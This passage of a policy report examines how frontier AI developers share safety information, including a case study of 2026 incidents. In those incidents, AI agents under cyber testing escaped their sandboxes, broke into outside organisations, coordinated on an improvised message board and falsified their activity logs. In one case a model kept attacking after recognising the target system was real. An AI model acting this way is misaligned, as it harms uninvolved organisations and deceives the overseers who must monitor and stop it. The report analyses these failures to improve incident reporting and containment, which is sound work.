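The Frontier Model Forum has been responsible for setting up information sharing since its launch in July 2023, but its members took 20 months to sign an agreement. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what it would cover and what legal protections they needed, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

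During that time the Forum tried something simpler, which was to help notify researchers at the other companies about material that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its models. This was a cautious start, because the two companies were publishing the material anyway.

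The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share an attacker's likely identity, method or network addresses.
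- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

An ordinary ISAC could handle the threats. Jailbreaks resemble flaws in medical devices, because a trick that works on one company's model may work on another's. The third category, dangerous capabilities, has no close parallel in the other sectors. Boeing has no reason to warn Airbus that a new aircraft has an alarming and unexpected ability. But if OpenAI finds that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, Google's next model may well do the same, and Google would benefit from testing for it early.

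Incidents are not one of the three categories, although the Forum thinks companies should share near misses voluntarily. If a developer's AI agents break out of a test, as happened in 2026, the developer could report the agents' abilities as a capability of concern. An account of what its staff overlooked fits the categories less well, though other developers might learn more from it.

### Nine permitted uses

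Members may use what they receive only for certain purposes. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine:

| Purpose | What a member may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Get better at detecting attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change how it trains a model in order to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
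| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform its internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
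| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

Distribution limits, such as Traffic Light Protocol labels, control who may read a report. They work well if the danger comes from people outside the group. But an AI developer may also worry about what the intended readers will do with the report, because they work for its rivals.

Suppose Google warns the other five companies that a new training method has made a model much better at breaking into computers. If the warning carried only a RED label, a researcher at Meta could not tell a colleague about it but could still try the method on Meta's next model. The list of permitted uses rules that out because making a model more capable is not on it. The list also bars Microsoft's sales staff from using a report about a flaw in an Anthropic model to win a customer.

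The Aviation ISAC's contract also restricts use, barring members from building what they learn into a product. The Forum could not copy that rule because an AI developer's safeguards are part of its product, so it needed a list that distinguishes uses that make a product safer from uses that make it more powerful.

That distinction is hard to enforce. A leaked report may appear in the press, but a company that misuses a report internally leaves little evidence. The Meta researcher could claim that she would have thought of the training method herself. Some of the permitted uses also overlap with ordinary development. A safety team can test how well a model hacks to judge how dangerous it is, and engineers can use the same test to measure their progress in improving its programming skills.

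The Forum says it brings together the teams that work directly on solutions to these risks, which should help. A firmer rule would keep shared reports from staff who work on making models more capable. The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether it contains such a rule or what happens to a member that breaks it.

The nine uses listed in the agreement do not include warning a government or a developer outside the Forum, though another part of the agreement may allow this. If no other part does, the agreement is too strict, whereas the Aviation ISAC's contract is too loose because it lets members hand almost anything to the authorities.

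### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information of the kinds covered by the agreement. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

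None of the examples is clearly a warning about a new dangerous capability. Members may have shared such warnings and had good reason not to say so publicly. But collections of jailbreaks are easier to share, because researchers often find new ones and a company loses little by admitting that its model is vulnerable to some. It would lose more by telling five rivals that a model it is about to sell could help someone make a weapon.

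There appear to be no independent assessments and no public figures for how many reports were made, how many members contributed or how many fixes resulted. The only evidence of success comes from the Forum, which depends on the companies it describes. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each of its three categories, as Health-ISAC does for its targeted alerts. Even a total of zero for capabilities of concern would be useful information.

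The Forum also lacks some important developers, including xAI and China's DeepSeek. In February it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

### Adversarial distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. It has many legitimate uses, but it becomes adversarial when a company uses it to copy a rival's model on a large scale, in breach of the rival's terms of service.

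Some of the Forum's members reportedly began sharing information about adversarial distillation in April 2026. The updates listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* do not include an announcement of this, so it is unclear what the members exchange. They have a practical reason to cooperate, because someone copying a model can spread questions over many accounts at several companies, so each company sees only part of the pattern.

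The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, made the safety case to Congress that June. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said that the student model acquires the teacher model's abilities but not its safeguards. Foreign rivals can use the copy to develop their own AI faster, and state-linked hackers can then use that AI against the United States. If the copier releases its model openly, anyone can misuse it with no safeguards to stop them.

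The point about safeguards is sound, because a developer that teaches its model to refuse questions about pathogens gains little safety if a copy answers them. But Meserole went too far when he told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without action on distillation. A water company that fixes a weak login is safer whichever model the attacker uses. He also pointed out that attackers have used DeepSeek's model and that DeepSeek has been accused of copying American ones, but this does not show that any copied abilities helped the attackers.

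The commercial motive is just as clear, because a company that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it and can charge less than the original developer. The sharing probably serves both safety and commercial purposes, and the balance depends on the case. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about accounts collecting thousands of answers about virology, the main benefit is safety, but if the accounts are collecting answers for a customer service chatbot, OpenAI is mostly protecting its revenue.

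The companies should be able to exchange the technical signs of copying, but antitrust law makes it safer for each company to decide alone which customers to turn away. Meserole asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

This sharing is not a good test of whether developers will report their own failures. A company whose model has been copied is a victim, like an airline that criminals have attacked. It loses little by reporting the copying and gains directly if its rivals help stop the copier.

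### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned three federal bodies to set up an AI-ISAC: the Department of Homeland Security, the White House cyber director's office, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. The plan's rationale was that AI threats affect every sector, so a warning about an AI system that banks and hospitals both use should reach both.

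The centre does not appear to have opened by late November 2026. The last detailed news came in February, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still passing between agencies and that there was no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were considering several options and how to balance government and industry leadership. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the centre well enough that the industry would not feel the need to set up a parallel group later.

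The government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. AI developers and essential services use it to share flaws that AI systems have found and to avoid duplicating each other's work, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The number of flaws is a problem. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month of a joint project. It also warns that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers.

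Gold Eagle's role soon shrank. In August, CISA described the initiative as a way to sort reports and remove duplicates before they enter an existing disclosure system, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Gold Eagle does not replace the usual channels for reporting incidents, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. A developer could use it to report that its model had found a flaw in a browser, but it is not designed for a report that the model helps novices grow a virus.

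The AI-ISAC may have the same limit. The Action Plan describes the centre's purpose as sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. That description clearly covers a warning about stolen model weights, but it may not cover one about a dangerous capability.

It is also unclear which agency would lead. In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that this would give AI companies access to federal services such as threat intelligence and help after an attack, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to get that status one day, but that agencies would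 fight over which of them should lead.

CISA does not seem to be winning. By November the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of its new AI task force (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. A future AI-ISAC might have to fit those standards, which would be another reason for delay.

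### Existing channels or new ones?

The IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the AI-ISAC is unnecessary. It says that AI is only one of an attacker's tools, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing. It also says that a hospital needs advice on all the threats it faces, in order of importance, and that its own sector's centre can best provide this. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and the government can share any intelligence it has about them through existing channels.

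The argument is convincing for attacks that use AI, because a fraudulent email is much the same problem for a hospital whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument does not work for dangers that come from the models themselves, because a centre that specialises in cyberattacks has no particular expertise in judging whether a chatbot's answers about a toxin are dangerous. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members.

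Meserole, speaking for the Forum, similarly told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. He pointed to the Forum's agreement, the ISACs and the direct contacts that many developers have with CAISI. He too was defending his own organisation, but he is probably right about speed, because the Forum's members needed 20 months to reach an agreement and the AI-ISAC was still a plan after 16 months.

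He also asked that channels carry a few important warnings instead of a large volume of data. The decline of CISA's automated exchange supports his view.

The telecoms industry's existing information sharing centre sits inside CISA and deals with natural disasters and physical threats as well as cyberattacks. In May 2026 AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, or C2 ISAC, a private nonprofit that deals only with cyberattacks. According to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026), the companies' security chiefs make up its board, and its director, Valerie Moon, previously worked at CISA and the FBI. The new centre planned to begin work in June.

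BriefGlance suggests that the companies wanted to exchange sensitive technical information faster than a partnership with government allows. That is plausible, though the article reads much like a press release. The case shows that Andersen had reason to worry about parallel groups. If a government takes years to design an AI-ISAC, the companies may settle on their own arrangements first.

The C2 ISAC has eight members, which makes it close to the Forum in size, and they compete for the same customers. It is therefore better evidence that a few direct rivals will set up a joint centre than the Aviation ISAC, which includes many airports. The security chiefs on the C2 ISAC's board can also commit their companies' security departments to act on a warning more easily than a policy or legal executive could.

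However, the telecoms companies mostly face the same outside attackers. When Verizon tells AT&T how hackers got into its network, it admits a weakness without saying that its own product is dangerous. AI developers can copy the C2 ISAC's structure for threats such as theft of model weights. For capabilities of concern, they will need board members who understand biology and chemistry as well as computer security.

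### A threat fusion centre

None of these channels gives developers much access to what intelligence agencies know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), a July article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, proposed an AI threat fusion centre to improve the link between the government and the developers. A fusion centre is a place where analysts from different organisations combine their information.

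Hersman was writing soon after a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the government's reason was a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on 30 June after an agreement with the government. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along because they had no standard process or agreed facts.

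Hersman expects the next dispute to be harder if it concerns biology. Cyberattacks are common, so defenders know roughly how an attacker would use a model that finds software flaws, and organisations such as ISACs already exist to warn them. Biological attacks are rare, and government and industry have no established way to share information about them. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but she accepts that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

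The strongest argument for involving the government is that it may have information about threats that developers lack. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help a novice with one step in growing a virus. The developer can't easily tell whether that matters. The finding is urgent if a hostile group has the equipment and is stuck on exactly that step, but it matters much less if every group that has tried found the step easy. An intelligence agency may know which is true, while the six companies could share everything they know with each other and still not be able to tell.

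According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share intelligence with developers.

But secrecy makes information harder to use, a problem the Aviation ISAC avoids by excluding classified material. A fusion centre would have to limit access to a few cleared people at each company, who might then be unable to explain to their own engineers why a safeguard has to change. It would help if the government also issued a short unclassified version, such as a list of topics on which models should refuse to help.

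Trust is a bigger problem, because a company that lost two products for 18 days may hesitate to tell the same government about the next worrying result. A fusion centre would need a separation like the one between NASA and the FAA, so that the officials who discuss early findings with a developer do not decide whether it may sell the model. The separation would need an exception for imminent danger, and developers should know in advance what that exception covers.

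### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set rules for developers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It appears not to have launched by late November.

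*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that the companies modelled the planned Authority on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The reports do not explain how the Authority would enforce its standards.

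李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, gives the fullest public summary of the Authority's planned work. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide testing with CAISI.

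That list does not include sharing warnings between developers, and neither does the White House accord of September 2026. The accord's four commitments concern internal controls, a team to apply them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

It makes sense to keep information sharing out of the Authority, because developers will be careful about what they admit there if it certifies the auditors who judge their compliance. The rules on incident reports will still affect how freely the Forum's members share, so the Forum and the Authority should agree early on which events require a formal report.

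Keeping the Forum and the Authority separate also lets them have different members. Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the earlier plan for a regulator, and 李 reports that Meta will probably fall outside the Authority's first round of evaluations. If the companies merged the two bodies, Meta might leave both, and the other five companies would stop receiving its warnings.

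One person who had worked with the Forum doubted the Authority would solve much and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. The Authority could answer that criticism by publishing what it tests and which companies fail. The Forum, which has shared information since 2025, could answer it sooner by publishing its totals.

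## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into outside organisations during security tests. Google confirmed a similar case in September. The developers were testing how well their models could hack and meant them to attack only simulated targets.

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and have agreed to share information about risks. The incidents are therefore a good test of whether a warning from one developer reaches the others in time to help.

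### Who learned what, and when

Several of the cases happened in tests run by Irregular, a company that builds test environments for AI developers.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure | Known notice to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already found the break-in | EU authorities, date unclear | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI's public post |
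| Anthropic's models break into three organisations in Irregular tests, from April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of them | Not stated | 30 July | Anthropic's public call for other developers to check their tests |
| An OpenAI model breaks into a website in an Irregular test | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | By 5 August | None known |
| A Meta model breaks into a company in an Irregular test | Unclear | Unclear | Not stated | 5 August | None known |
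| A Google model is involved in a similar case in an Irregular test, May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | None known |

The last column does not rule out private warnings between the companies. The Forum's members share information in confidence and would have little reason to announce a particular warning.

OpenAI's post worked as a public warning. It prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started the review on 23 July, two days after the post, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found all three incidents. The full review covered 141,006 test runs.

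The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation had probably gone about three months without knowing that a model had entered its systems. In the most serious case, the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed the attack on its systems and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also found the name of an OpenAI computer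 during its own investigation.

An ISAC could have helped. If Hugging Face had sent that computer name to other AI companies on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it immediately. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the name, so the companies might have saved less than four days. Even one day could have mattered, because on 19 July the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network.

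### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cyber test, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

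The people leading the response on 5 July did not understand the importance of the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). As with the Washington collision, the organisation already had much of the information it needed but did not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

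A forum can't pass on a warning that has not reached the managers who deal with the forum. Researchers who run tests should therefore be able to report directly to the forum, and security managers should see those reports too.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

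The investigators could study only a limited period, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the signs in May.

According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively the company had responded. These limits matter more than the dates, because other developers can learn from the report how a group of agents might behave, but not why OpenAI carried on testing after seeing several warnings.

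OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outsiders, since the law did not require it. But an investigator who needs the company's permission to ask a question lacks the independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which could examine the FAA's decisions before the Washington collision and publicly blame the agency.

### Did the cases have the same cause?

The Irregular cases had at least one cause in common. The test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were misconfigured. Anthropic had instructed its models that they had no internet access, so the models initially took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise.

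In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. OpenAI described the same kind of coincidence in its Irregular case, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The two companies may have used the same exercise, but neither account establishes that.

Irregular has made it harder to tell how many separate problems there were. It said that the public disclosures concerned "the same underlying issue" and came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the case of the matching website name, the one it examined in detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's account gave no total number of incidents.

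In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's software. Correcting Irregular's settings would not have stopped them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access to make a test realistic. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people outside the exercise (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

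In all of these cases, capable agents pursued a goal persistently and the people running the tests did not stop them in time. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That is a fair description of the open connection, but it is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued the attack. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it realised the system was real, but three incidents are too few to establish that newer models are safer.

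### Could an earlier warning have prevented some of them?

An earlier warning probably could have prevented some of the break-ins. Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to look. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, dates them between April and July. A similar search in early June would have been too late for the April incidents but could have exposed the open connection before the later ones.

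It is less clear that anyone would have acted on a warning in June. OpenAI would have reported that an agent had found an odd way to leave messages and had got online. Anthropic might not have searched its records in response. It searched in July after learning that another developer's models had broken into a well-known company.

OpenAI's best opportunity to warn other developers was probably 6 July. By then it knew about the administrator-level break-in to its internal service and was already telling JFrog about the flaw. In a sentence or two, it could have told other developers that agents had taken over a system during a cyber test, and advised them to check whether their own tests were properly isolated. Anthropic might then have found its incidents more than two weeks earlier, although Hugging Face would have benefited more from OpenAI heeding the warning itself.

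The Irregular cases could also have led to a warning, but only if someone had noticed them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the faulty settings until the July review. Google's test took place in May, but it is unclear when Google or Irregular realised what had happened. If either knew then, warning Irregular's other customers could have prevented some of the later incidents.

Irregular was in the best position to send that warning because it knew which developers used its tests. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their cases by 5 August. Irregular may have alerted them, or they may have looked for cases after reading Anthropic's post. Developers should not have to depend on either, so their contracts with a testing company should require it to tell every affected customer about a dangerous fault within a day, without naming the customer that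 found it.

### Does a faulty test fit the Forum's agreement?

A wrongly configured test environment does not fit neatly into any of the agreement's three categories.

The closest fit is vulnerabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as weaknesses that may compromise the "safety, security, or intended functionality" of AI models. The Forum's examples all concern the model or its safeguards, but the fault at Irregular was in the network around the model. An open internet connection could count as a vulnerability only on a broad reading, because it makes a test unsafe.

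Threats fit these cases less well, because the models were the attackers rather than the targets. An ordinary cyber ISAC could still share the traces the models left, as it would for a human attacker.

The category "capabilities of concern" would cover what OpenAI's agents showed they could do, but it is less useful for the Irregular cases. Anthropic says its models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Other developers already knew that models could do this, but they needed to know that the test machines were online.

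The Forum should add a fourth category for failures of testing, containment and monitoring, including near misses such as an agent that reaches the internet but harms nobody. Members can share such cases under a broad reading of the present agreement, but a company's lawyer may read it more narrowly during an incident.

On 4 August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 organisations including Nvidia, published plans for a separate exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and review everything from the model to its test environment and suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The plan addresses the right problem, but its backers were still asking for help in writing the rules. Leading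 developers may also be reluctant to describe their most sensitive failures to so many participants.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

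The definition explains why. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the developer has to report this only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

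In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR and Redwood reported the falsified logs 16 days after Snow's statement.

The law's exception for tests probably does not settle the matter. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make agents deceive the company or attack outsiders. Their reading is closer to the law's wording.

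The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial damage and injured nobody. But OpenAI later called it a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it revealed no greater danger. Snow's conclusion was defensible, but the rule is badly designed, because a developer must report an incident only if it shows a greater risk, and officials need the report to judge whether it does.

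New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

### GovAI's proposals

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September paper from the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from companies, outside researchers and government testers, not through mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

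Kara recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious enough cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to correct failures and share what they learned, and officials would check that they had made the corrections. He also wants more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an agent, which could have saved Hugging Face several days of uncertainty.

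Finally, he suggests a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. The FAA's waiver for pilots works similarly. An AI version should protect a developer that promptly reports an honest mistake, but not one that keeps running a test after learning that agents are attacking outsiders.

Kara's proposal on near misses conflicts with the Forum's view that companies should mostly share them voluntarily. The Hugging Face case supports the proposal, because a duty to report the administrator-level break-in of 5 July might have forced OpenAI's senior staff to find out what the agents were doing before restarting the tests.

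However, regulators could easily receive too many reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models, according to an Axios story summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. If officials received a separate report on each case, they could miss the few that mattered.

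A workable rule would require developers to report promptly whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or gains administrator control of an internal one. They could report less serious attempts as totals at regular intervals. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them.

### What the developers have changed

OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if staff do not answer an alert. These changes address the failures of June and July. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company now knows what to look for.

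The new response plan covers notifying affected parties where appropriate, but OpenAI's description of it does not mention warning other developers. The plan should include such warnings, because JFrog's other customers and Irregular's other clients may face the same danger even if no one has attacked them yet.

Anthropic promised to monitor its tests and check its suppliers more closely. It also planned an outside review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. That review could be more informative than the Hugging Face investigation if METR is also free to examine Anthropic's decisions.

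AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. On 1 October it published an account of the changes for other testers to use. Irregular also plans a paper on good practice, but gave no date for it when it published its findings.

In October, agents in a test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents did not reach any private data. By then the earlier break-ins had been public for more than two months, so a forum should ask testing companies to confirm that they have made the necessary changes, not just that they have read the warning.

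## Warning others without passing on dual-use detail

A warning about a misconfigured test network contains little that a criminal could use. It is harder to warn other developers that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the best evidence may be the instructions the model produced. The sender must give them enough detail to protect the public while revealing as little as possible to anyone who steals the warning.

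### The parts of a warning

A full warning has six parts, and few readers need all of them.

| Part | Who needs it in order to act | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| That a finding exists | Every developer that may have the same problem | Usually small, but it can draw attention to the danger |
| Which systems are affected | The same developers | Attackers learn which model to try |
| How severe it is | Managers who decide how quickly to respond | Attackers learn that the method is worth pursuing |
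| What to do | Staff who run tests and maintain safeguards | Small if the advice is general |
| The evidence | People who decide whether the finding is true | Large if it includes the model's answers |
| The steps to reproduce it | People who repair the affected model, and perhaps an outside tester | Largest |

Another developer can usually use the first four parts to start testing its own model and tightening its safeguards, without reading the first model's outputs.

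The steps to reproduce a problem matter most to whoever has to fix it, such as the maker of a faulty insulin pump. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model already has those steps, so it may not need to send them to anyone. But if Google found a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would need the exact wording of the prompts.

Even advice can reveal a finding. If a forum told its members to block questions about one particular toxin, anyone who saw the advice would know which toxin to ask about. The forum could instead ask members to review a list of 20 topics that includes the toxin. This broader request hides the finding better, but it takes longer to carry out and may lead models to refuse more questions from legitimate scientists.

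### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes several ways this can happen, and three are especially relevant to warnings about AI.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for someone with the skill to work out the details. Just learning that something is possible can encourage people to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public, which can help an attacker who has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best.

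Removing the instructions from a warning deals with the data hazard but leaves some other information hazards. For example, the warning "Our model helps novices with a dangerous biological task" contains no method, but an attacker could learn from it that asking a model may be worthwhile.

Withholding information also carries risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

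Biologists have dealt with these problems for longer than AI developers. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue against a simple choice between openness and secrecy, since both can cause harm. American officials' concern about bioterrorism, for example, prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. But secrecy can leave well-meaning people to repeat a dangerous mistake. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Their government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Critics replied that the paper could help someone misuse smallpox, a related virus.

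The Australian argument also supports warnings between AI developers, because their next models may share a dangerous ability. That doesn't mean the warning should be public, since only a few companies could build such a model by mistake.

Lewis and colleagues suggest disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. How much to disclose depends partly on who the bad actors are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know an easily discovered fact, so sharing it widely mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, sharing the same fact can be dangerous, because some of them would never have found it alone. A model that helps novices creates this second danger, so a developer shouldn't publish a method merely because an expert could have worked it out.

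How much a detail helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker lacks. Many dangerous projects require several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to share. A developer may not know which piece that is, and this is another reason to involve outside experts.

They also recommend thinking about disclosure before the research begins. At a conference in 2011, a virologist described experiments on bird flu, and a US advisory board later recommended against publishing the resulting papers. By then the dispute itself was drawing attention to the work. Before running a dangerous-capability test, an AI developer should likewise decide who may see the results.

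### How the risk of a leak grows

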